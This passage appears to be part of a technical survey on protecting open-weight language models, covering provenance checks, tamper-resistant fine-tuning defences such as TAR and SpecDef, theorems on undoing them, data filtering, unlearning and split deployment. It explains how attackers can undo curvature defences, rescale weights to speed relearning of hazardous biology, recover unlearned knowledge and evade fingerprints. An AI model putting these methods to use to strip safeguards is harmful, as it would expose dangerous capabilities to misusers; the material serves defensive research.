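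Other methods compare how models behave internally. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of neurons that are active together and compares their activity on the same texts. It treats a correlation above 0.5 as strong evidence of common origin. After layer removal had cut half the parameters, a Llama 2 model scored 0.60 and Vicuna scored 0.97. SOLAR 10.7B, the up-scaled model with repeated layers described earlier, passed narrowly, scoring 0.57 against the Mistral model it came from. Two generations of Qwen models scored 0.58, so a score at this level may not distinguish an edited copy from a later model in the same series.

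In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of identifying related models, using models from seven families. Two methods that compare weights found 92% and 94% of related pairs with no false matches. Both worked less well after pruning that removed whole parts of a model, and one failed almost completely. Three methods that compare internal states found every related pair but also wrongly matched between 71% and 100% of unrelated pairs. At least one of these three might have done better with a stricter threshold, since its average score was 0.99 for related pairs and 0.75 for unrelated ones.

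Their own method made no errors in that comparison and remained stable after pruning. It records how much each layer changes the state relative to the state's length, along with two related measures. It then compares layers at the same relative depth, so it could be sensitive to reordering. In the toy network, the relative changes are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.95. Swapping layers 2 and 3 without altering either one changes these values to 0.50, 0.89 and 0.83.

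Developers can also train a recognisable response, or fingerprint, into a model before release. The fingerprint in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) survived fine-tuning and moderate pruning, whereas the one in *EverTracer* (2025) had a success rate of 72% after one kind of pruning and below 30% after three others. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) examines only a model's outputs, so changes to the model's layers don't directly obstruct it, but the tester also needs records of the original model's training data. Fingerprints can also mislead, and *SELF* (2025) considers an attacker who alters a copied model until its fingerprint resembles that of an unrelated one.

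### Who runs the check

Tracing a model's ancestry shows where it came from, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests. A hosting platform could use ancestry to decide which uploads to test again, and a developer could use it to enforce a licence. Casper and colleagues discuss ancestry tracing as a way to monitor how open-weight models spread. They note that these models often pass between many people, which gives more of them the chance to insert a backdoor and makes it harder to establish who is responsible.

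These checks work only if someone runs them. A careful user can reject an altered file, and a platform can remove a republished model that no longer refuses harmful requests, which makes such models harder for less skilled people to obtain. But an attacker who removes layers from a private copy has no reason to check its signature and never has to submit it to a platform.

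## What has been proved about inserting layers

Some defences try to make harmful fine-tuning slow or useless, which methods that train a model to refuse with parts missing do not address. Insertion is the most important graph edit for these defences, because inserted layers can change how quickly a model learns without changing any of its outputs, including its refusals. A defender can therefore insert layers to slow training, and an attacker can reverse the slowdown in the same way.

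### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented an early defence of this kind, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for 64 steps, measures how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original weights so that more of it would survive. The objective resembles the one for training with parts missing, with a simulated attack a in place of the edit:

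λ₁ × average over attacks a of R(a(θ)) + λ₂ × B(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model after the attack, and R and B again penalise a failed safeguard and a loss of ordinary ability.

The choice of R made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the error became huge during the first few steps of the attack but stayed low at later steps. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish.

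WMDP is a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. On its biosecurity questions, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. The defended model averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The same attacks raised the score of a model defended with RMU, an earlier method, from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, and some attacks that train only a small set of added weights still defeated it. TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model.

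TAR has done badly in later tests. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, summarise a study by Qi and colleagues in which changing the random seed, the training software, the schedule or the data overturned the original conclusions. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared TAR with four other methods on a small Qwen model, and TAR came last in all nine tests. In one, fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests to 91.2% with TAR, 56.0% with plain safety training and 18.2% with PATCHER, the paper's own method. Rival researchers may not have tuned TAR as well as its developers would, but a gap that large is hard to explain by tuning alone.

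PATCHER simulates longer attacks than TAR. To keep this affordable, it records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for several training steps, minimising

α × loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss(θ)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts safe answers. Its advantage depended on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on another dataset, harmful requests succeeded 71.4% of the time, close to the 76.1% for plain safety training.

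An attacker can also train for longer than the developer simulated. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences, not including TAR, to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it began. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final StrongREJECT scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

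Results from a single run can be misleading too. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores for RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal states on harmful text toward random noise. In one attack setting, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three random seeds. A newer defence, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5, so RepNoise looked better with the first seed and worse with the other two.

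### Why sharp curvature slows training

None of these methods came with a proof that fine-tuning would be slow. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a released model that would slow any later training. They were left with curvature after ruling out two other options. They rejected trapping the attacker in a poor solution because such traps are rare and hard to find, and they rejected starting the model far from the harmful solution because pretrained models are already close to most tasks.

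Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight against the slope of the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the slope of the loss from the weight w. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. If the loss is (c/2)w², its slope is cw and its curvature is c, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc. When η is above 2/c, this factor is below −1, and w overshoots the minimum by more each time. Sharper curvature therefore requires a smaller learning rate.

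That would not matter much if the model had only one weight, since a step of 1/c reaches the minimum immediately. The slowdown comes from the other weights, which have to use the same learning rate. Consider

loss = ½(La² + b²)

With η = 1/L, the sharp weight a reaches its minimum in one step, but each step only multiplies b by 1 − 1/L. Reducing b to a tenth of its starting value takes 22 steps if L is 10, about 2,300 if L is 1,000, and about 2.3 million if L is a million. A very small learning rate can also make an update too small to change the stored weight, because computer arithmetic has limited precision. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models do not learn at all at learning rates below about one millionth.

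For smooth convex losses, which have a single valley, the best possible method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2Ld²/ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and L is now an upper limit on the curvature. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies this number by about 100. The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger L weakens the guarantee that training will be fast. It does not prove that a particular training run will be slow, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

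### How SpecDef raises curvature and keeps the outputs

Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can raise curvature through the weight matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors along its main directions. Their Theorem 3 shows that the sharpest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a chosen matrix, multiplied by terms that depend on the rest of the network. The bound is weak when those terms are close to zero, so some matrices are better choices than others.

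In this work a "layer" is a linear layer, which is a single matrix multiplication. One transformer layer contains several of them.

For example, suppose a linear layer multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 1. The developer changes this weight to 1,000,000 and inserts a second linear layer with a weight of 0.000001, so the output is still 1. With a squared-error loss, ½(output − target)², the curvature along a weight is the square of everything that multiplies it. This was 1 for the original weight before the change, and it is 10¹² for the inserted weight. Any learning rate above 2 × 10⁻¹² would make the inserted weight overshoot by more at each step.

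Rosati and colleagues use the term "spectral reparameterization" for a change that raises the largest curvature above a chosen level while keeping the outputs the same, or nearly the same. Their version, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of selected matrices by a factor α, then inserts a linear layer after each matrix to undo the change. In most of the language-model experiments, SpecDef altered the 25 largest singular values of five randomly chosen matrices. The calculation takes seconds and needs no training. Even with α at one billion, scores on the five benchmarks tested moved by at most one point.

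SpecDef is itself a function-preserving graph edit, like *LLaMA Pro*'s insertion of zeroed layers. This is also its most obvious weakness, because anyone with the weights can multiply each altered matrix by its compensating layer to recover the original. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not try to hide the inserted layers because their later theorem also applies to hidden versions.

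### Results against ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is still a meaningful test of SpecDef if the person doing it leaves the inserted layers alone. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B to relearn biosecurity knowledge that ELM, an unlearning method, had suppressed. They did the same with models protected by ten earlier defences. The table gives the average number of steps needed to score 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions.

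| Model | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 20 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |

TAR made relearning take more than six times as long at the highest learning rate, but that was still only 66 steps, which is a very short training run. With SpecDef, every run at every learning rate ended in collapse, which the researchers define as a doubling of the model's error in predicting text. They count this as a success for the defence because it leaves the attacker with a damaged model.

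A multiplier α that is too small can help the attacker. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the undefended model needed 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of 0.62. With α at 10,000, the average score was already 0.62 after 13 steps, although at least one of the three runs had collapsed. With α at one million, every run collapsed and no average score exceeded 0.05. A 20-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. At one learning rate, setting α to 1,000 cut the steps needed from 580 to 16, while setting it to 10,000 made every run collapse. This is probably because higher curvature also means steeper slopes, so training progresses faster as long as its steps remain stable.

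Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef against Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, three training methods that might get around it because they estimate curvature and adjust their steps to it. Muon did best, but even Muon failed in every run once α reached 100,000.

SpecDef slows all training, whether harmful or harmless. A deployer could not adapt a protected model to medical records or a new language without first removing the protection. It therefore best suits a developer who wants to prevent anyone from weakening a safeguard by accident. Rosati and colleagues call this the safety setting and distinguish it from the security setting, where someone tries to defeat the defence.

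### Theorems 7 and 8

Two theorems address the security setting. Theorem 7 identifies what a defence of this type has to change. It concerns networks that alternate linear layers with fixed activation functions, which act on each number separately, and it makes two assumptions:

- The inputs have a limited length.
- The activation functions and their first two derivatives are approximately non-expansive, meaning that they barely enlarge the difference between two inputs.

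Under these assumptions, a function-preserving change can raise the largest curvature without limit only by altering the weight matrices. The inputs and the activation functions can each multiply the curvature by no more than a fixed amount, which leaves only the matrices. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to transformers under mild conditions, including that normalisation never divides by a number too close to zero.

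Theorem 8 gives a price for undoing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value of any of the n weight matrices. For any whole number k, inserting at most

(k − 1) × n

linear layers is enough to bring the largest singular value down to M^(1/k) or less, without changing the outputs.

If M is 10⁶ and k is 3, the new maximum is 10^(6/3) = 100. The idea behind the proof is that stretching once by 1,000,000 is the same as stretching three times by 100. The one-number network has two linear layers, so n is 2 and the theorem allows up to (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 insertions. The weight of 1,000,000 becomes three weights of 100, and the weight of 0.000001 becomes three weights of 0.01. The output is still 1, but the highest curvature along any one weight drops from 10¹² to 10⁴.

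The k an attacker needs grows slowly as the defender raises M. If the defender squares M, from 10⁶ to 10¹², the attacker only has to double k, from 3 to 6, to get back to 100. Raising M takes the defender almost no compute, while raising k means the attacker has to train a bigger model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training in this way cannot provide a security guarantee, because a determined attacker can undo it with compute that grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

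Theorem 8 gives an upper limit on how much an attacker needs to add to the model, but a smaller addition may be enough. For SpecDef, an attacker clearly needs less, since merging the compensating layers back adds nothing to the model. The researchers consider other shortcuts unlikely because simple rescaling and lower numerical precision ruined the model when they tried them, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that no other shortcut exists. A defender therefore can't use the theorem to guarantee that an attack will require adding at least a certain amount.

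### What the insertion cost in practice

The theorem limits the singular values of individual matrices but does not directly establish how quickly the whole network will train. Rosati and colleagues measured training speed in two experiments. In the first, they applied SpecDef to one linear layer of the unlearned Llama model. The table shows the smallest number of added layers that let the model relearn the biosecurity material. The undefended version relearned it in 80 steps in this experiment.

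| Multiplier α | Linear layers added | Multiplier per layer | Steps to score about 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 1 | 316 | 130 |
| 10⁶ | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10⁹ | 3 | 178 | 30 |

The third column is α^(1/k), where k is one more than the number of added layers. With one fewer insertion, the last two rows would each have a multiplier of 1,000 per layer, and training at that level still made the model collapse. The results therefore fit the theorem well. When the defence became 10,000 times stronger, going from 10⁵ to 10⁹, the attacker needed only two more linear layers in a model that has more than 200.

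Undoing the defence takes more parameters when every layer is defended. The test used SmolLM2-360M, a small model with a safeguard that ordinary fine-tuning removed within ten steps. SpecDef increased the model's size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defence then required about 4 times as many parameters when α was 100,000, 6 times as many when it was one million, and 10 times as many when it was ten million. More parameters were needed because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together, so the attacker has to reduce each of them further.

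These factors are approximate. For the largest α, the paper gives a total of 4.99 billion parameters, which is 5.7 times the size of the defended model and 13.9 times the size of the original. Neither ratio matches the reported factor of 10. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the average time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

At this scale the extra training takes very little compute. If the same factors applied to an 8-billion-parameter model that SpecDef had doubled to 16 billion, the attacker would have to train between 64 and 160 billion parameters. That would stop most people with a single graphics card, but a professional team could do it and republish the result.

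### Defences that do not raise curvature

Rosati and colleagues prove results only for defences that work by raising curvature, although they state in their main text that their attack applies to any method that maximises the time needed for harmful training. In an appendix, they examined the weights of earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise, and found singular values close to those of the undefended model. They accept that their framework "does not rule out" these methods as a class.

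Their explanation is that the earlier defences leave the model where the loss for harmful training is nearly flat, so ordinary training makes little progress. To test this, the researchers used mild spectral reparameterization as an attack, raising the curvature enough to steepen the loss but not enough to cause collapse. They repeated the relearning test at a learning rate where the defences had held for 510 steps. RepNoise failed after 26 steps and RMU after 23. TAR did better, with an average score of 51% after 70 steps and at least one collapsed run. The undefended model also needed fewer steps, 20 instead of 100, so part of the effect was a general speedup in training.

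In this experiment, the attacker edited the graph and then fine-tuned the model, a combination that the studies of training with parts missing did not test. The inserted layers did not change the model's answers, so a safety test run between the two steps would have found nothing wrong. However, they reduced the amount of training the attacker then needed.

### Why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

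Removing all information about a harmful task from a model before release does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to teach the model that task. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

The measure of information is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, which is zero when the two are independent. One measurement is how much the weights reveal about a harmful dataset, and the other is how much the model's internal representation reveals about the correct answers to a harmful task. A certificate would be a rule that turns such a measurement into a minimum number of training steps, valid for every model with the same value.

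Function-preserving edits defeat such a rule. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But in terms of the original weights, a now moves 100 times more slowly under gradient descent, and b moves 100 times faster. The certificate has to hold for both versions, which contain the same information, so it can guarantee no more steps than the faster version needs.

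In an experiment with a small BERT language model, the model took 280 steps to recover an ability removed by an unlearning procedure. A function-preserving rescaling reduced this to 25 steps without changing the model's outputs or internal representations. A certificate based on the information in this model could therefore guarantee at most 25 steps. The comparison used a single random seed, but one clear example is enough to limit a guarantee meant to hold in every case.

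The researchers also tested two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of which had been trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out. After the same fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 58.5% on the training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. Rescaling the filtered model raised its score to 69.3%. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account. The results on new questions are less clear, because rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, closing only about 60% of the gap with the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The comparison also did not include a rescaled unfiltered model, which might have learned faster too.

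### Recovery in one step from zero information

The limit from function-preserving edits would not matter much if every version of a model without the harmful information learned slowly. Rosati and colleagues rule this out with a very small example. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y is the same as X. The model computes

Z = aX

and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0, whatever the input, so it carries no information about the correct answer. No probe or other decoder could extract the answer from Z.

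The attacker fine-tunes with the squared-error loss. Because X² is always 1, the loss for every example is

½(a − 1)²

The slope of the loss at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1. The model now outputs X, which is always correct, so the loss is zero. Recovery took one step, the minimum possible. Before that step, the output contained no information about X, but the input already supplied everything the task required, so training only had to connect the input to the output.

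The same example also applies to data filtering. If the developer trains other parts of the model on harmless data and leaves a unchanged, the weights are independent of the excluded harmful dataset. Both measures of information are then zero, but the model still recovers in one step.

A small variation shows that a model with zero information may also never recover. Let the model compute Z = abX. If it is released with a = 0 and b = 1, it outputs zero and recovers in one step, as before. If it is released with both weights at 0, it also outputs zero, so the information is the same, but the slope is zero for both weights and gradient descent never moves them.

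Real models are far more complicated than this example, and unlearning or filtering can still slow an attack in practice. But the example rules out a guarantee based on these information measures alone. According to Rosati and colleagues, a certificate would also have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at every stage of training, for every permitted attack. They prove a formula for the maximum number of training steps an attacker needs for recovery under certain conditions, but a defender needs a guaranteed minimum.

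### What remains open

Neither paper proves that tamper resistance is impossible. A defence could still make every version of a model that computes the same function slow to train, but no one has shown how to build such a defence or proved that none can exist. It is also unknown whether guarantees are possible against training methods that rescaling does not affect, such as natural gradient descent, which measures each step by how much it changes the model's predictions.

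Some defences try to block harmful training signals without slowing all training. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes one that adds a "cubic layer" to stop harmful examples from producing gradients. This defence can hold only while it blocks every harmful example. A cubic function's derivatives grow without limit, so the layer may fall outside the assumptions of Theorem 7. But because the layer is an addition to the graph, the owner of the weights may be able to delete it. Rosati and colleagues see more promise in hardware attestation and encryption, which do not depend on how the model learns.

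The largest gap is that both papers count training steps, while some edits require none. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that methods without training made 16% to 96% of harmful requests succeed against TAR and another fine-tuning defence. A proof that fine-tuning is slow would not cover these methods, nor would it cover removing, repeating or reordering layers. No counterpart to Theorem 8 states how many layers an attacker has to remove or rearrange before a model stops refusing.

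## Withholding knowledge and locking execution

A safeguard inside an editable graph has to survive any edit the owner makes. Developers can avoid relying on such safeguards in two ways. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes little dangerous knowledge, or they can control where the model runs, so that users cannot edit it freely.

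### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others on a version without text on hazardous biology.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material and removes those above a threshold. Because the classifier processes so few documents, it used only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the search flags, including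 a lot of harmless science.

The researchers tested the models on the biosecurity questions in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately instead of seeing them side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing in that format. They showed no clear loss of unrelated abilities.

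O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaker, the defence that disrupts a model's internal states. Deployers might prune a model and then fine-tune it on ordinary text to restore its performance, which should not teach it the hazardous knowledge that was filtered out of its training data.

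### The cost of teaching the material later

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that fine-tuning one of the *Deep Ignorance* models for ten thousand steps costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker who can copy an existing dataset avoids that cost.

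Filtering looked weaker in a later test by Rosati and colleagues. At their highest learning rate, the strictly filtered model passed 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions after an average of 126 fine-tuning steps. At a third of that rate, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. Filtering still slowed the attack considerably, since an undefended Llama model needed only 10 and 20 steps to pass 60% at the same two rates. The filtered model scored 40.8% before any fine-tuning, which suggests that models can answer some of these questions using shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues tried to exclude, so some of the improvement may come from better test-taking.

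In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins to restore the missing knowledge. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, but an individual could afford even the most expensive case.

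Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can make the initial deficit much larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

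However, a large deficit does not guarantee slow recovery, which fits the limits on information-based certificates in the previous section. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. Their own method, also called DETER, filters out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes a step of gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make predictions worse on some of the removed documents.

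| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as document filtering did. Even so, that was only 2.09 million tokens, less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used. This may be partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, without learning many facts. When the fine-tuning continued, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

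### Why rearranging layers should not restore missing facts

A graph edit that only removes, repeats or reorders layers uses weights the model already has, so it should not be able to supply a fact that those weights do not contain. Fine-tuning can, because it adds new information from the attacker's data.

The only new information comes from the editor's choice of edit, which adds very little. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses on four-option questions. Its chance of getting 16 questions right is 1 in 4¹⁶, or 1 in 2³². A 32-layer model has 2³² subsets of layers, so searching them all might find one that answers all 16 correctly. The editor would need the answers to run this search, and the edited model would still be guessing on any other question. Allowing every possible order of the 32 layers raises the number of questions from 16 to only about 59.

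No one seems to have tested this argument by rearranging the layers of a filtered model. It also assumes that the weights contain nothing about the subject, but real filters miss some documents, and a model may be able to work out some facts from ordinary biology. An edit that improves reasoning, as repeating certain layers seems to do, could help the model work out those facts. The argument is weaker still for DETER, which trains on documents from the forbidden subject, even if only to make predictions worse.

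The closest experiment is a latent-space attack by O'Brien and colleagues. They searched for a disturbance to a model's internal states that would make it answer 32 biosecurity questions correctly, then tried the same disturbance on other questions. It was surprisingly effective when the prompt listed all the options, but not when the model scored each answer separately. They suspect the attack taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests. That explanation fits the argument, although disturbing a model's states is different from changing its layer order.

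### Unlearning may only hide knowledge

Unlearning trains a finished model further to suppress particular knowledge. An unlearned model can perform the same on a test as one trained on filtered data. To tell the two apart, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the suppressed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the recovered facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

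Unlearned models are more exposed to graph edits if their early layers still encode the suppressed knowledge, because an edit that bypasses the changes in later layers might recover it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning and found that they stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) and *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) both recovered suppressed knowledge by changing or pruning weights directly.

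Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested a form of reconnection that joins two models. They replaced the internal state at one layer of three unlearned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with the state from the original model, then ran the unlearned model's remaining layers as usual. With a suitable choice of layer, accuracy on biosecurity questions returned to about its original level in all three versions.

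This adds little as an attack, because anyone who has the original model can ask it the questions directly. It also doesn't show whether the knowledge came from the original model's states or from the unlearned model's own weights. Sharma and Trivedi therefore tried a change computed from the unlearned model alone. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, so at least some of the knowledge had survived in the unlearned model.

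Researchers can't yet reliably tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge by examining a finished model. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, point out that a model is certain to lack knowledge of a subject only if its developer trained it from scratch on data that excluded the subject. They propose a measure that takes less compute, which compares a model's internal states for a question about a subject with its states for the same question without the names. The differences point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter otherwise. The measure cleanly separated Harry Potter from invented authors in ten models. After unlearning, its correlation with how much knowledge an attacker could recover was only about 0.5 for one kind of attack, and the sign of the correlation depended on the attack.

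### Storing knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine researchers. Training a second, unfiltered model for them would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, present a cheaper option called GRAM. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the feed-forward part of every layer, whose output becomes

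output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text on virology activates only the core and the virology module, so much of what the model learns about virology ends up in that module. Removing the module then takes away most of the model's virology ability.

An 800-million-parameter model without a module resisted a short round of fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model in tests on four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Models of up to 5 billion parameters were also close to filtered ones before any fine-tuning. The separation is incomplete because the core of the 800-million-parameter model also learned from about half of the sensitive batches.

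GRAM uses layer removal as a defence, but this works only if the developer deletes the modules before release. If the download includes a module that is only switched off, a user can switch it back on by setting m to 1.

### Where filtering does not help

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding Circuit Breaker made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the same test.

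How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who can find the right paper could often read it without a model's help, but a model that can search the web may find and combine many papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that no one has directly tested whether large models also search worse when they don't know the subject.

How well filtering works also depends heavily on how a developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often do not publish how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work better for removing a whole field than a narrow scientific topic. It is unclear whether it can separate closely overlapping skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

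The most important limit of filtering is that it does not produce refusals. A refusal is a tendency to respond in a certain way, and it does not depend on a small set of facts that a developer could withhold. O'Brien and colleagues found that another group's models, trained on data with less toxic and harmful text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A filtered model that a graph edit has stopped from refusing would still be able to write threats or help with a fraud that needs only common knowledge.

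Filtering and refusal training can work together. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model did, which is evidence against the idea that a model needs to know about a subject to refuse questions about it.

### Why a check inside the model cannot enforce itself

The other approach is to control execution. The simplest version would be a check in the model's own software that hashes the graph and blocks execution if the hash has changed. However, the owner of the computer can delete this check or make it always pass.

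A developer could make the check harder to delete by scrambling the weights with a key derived from the hash of the correct graph. Removing the check would then leave the weights unreadable. But the computer has to unscramble them to run the model, so the owner can run the approved version once, copy the weights from memory, and load them into an ordinary program with any layer order.

Ordinary software has the same problem. In *A Generic Attack on Checksumming-Based Software Tamper Resistance*, Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005) defeated programs that inspect their own code. They changed the operating system so that the check read the original code while the processor ran an altered copy. Adding more checks of the same kind does not help, because they would also read the original code.

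Obfuscation is meant to solve this by rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. If a developer could perfectly obfuscate a model with a built-in safeguard, no one could find the safeguard to remove it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) defined perfect obfuscation to mean that whatever someone can efficiently work out from the rewritten code, they could also work out by submitting inputs and observing outputs. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

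The core of the proof uses two programs that share two secret numbers, α and β. The first returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input and returns 1 if that program returns β when given α. Someone who can only submit inputs will almost certainly never guess α, so to them the first program looks like one that always returns 0. Someone who has its code, however scrambled, can give that code to the second program and get a 1, so they learn something from the code that they did not learn from the outputs alone. The full proof combines the two programs into one.

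The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but some kinds of program may still be possible to obfuscate, and no one has shown that language models can't be. The theorem also allows weaker forms of obfuscation, including one that requires only that two programs of the same size with identical outputs become indistinguishable after rewriting. Cryptographers have since found ways to do this in theory, but the constructions known by the early 2020s were far too slow for a language model. The theorem also does not apply to a check that runs on a machine the user does not control.

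Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to use such a machine or a secret key. None of them lets users run the full model independently, so the model is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need for experiments such as removing layers or tracing refusals. Casper and colleagues therefore treat these methods as possible interim steps, during which the developer can watch for misuse before a full release.

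### Keeping some layers on a server

In a split deployment, the user's device runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user cannot remove, repeat or reorder individual layers on the server. The server can also inspect the states it receives, for example with a probe for harmful requests, and stop responding.

The user still controls the layers on the device and the connections to the server. The identity path lets the user bypass the server, which has the same effect as removing its layers. The protection therefore depends on how much ability the model loses without them. Holding back a quarter of the layers may not be enough to make the rest useless. After further training, the Llama model described earlier, which had a quarter of its layers removed, regained most of its classification ability, though much less of its maths ability. A user might also repeat the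 server's whole block by sending its output back to it, unless the server tracks what it has already processed.

The user can also try to rebuild the hidden layers by training a replacement on the inputs and matching outputs from exchanges with the server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion. It is not well understood how the difficulty grows with the size of the model and the share of it that is hidden.

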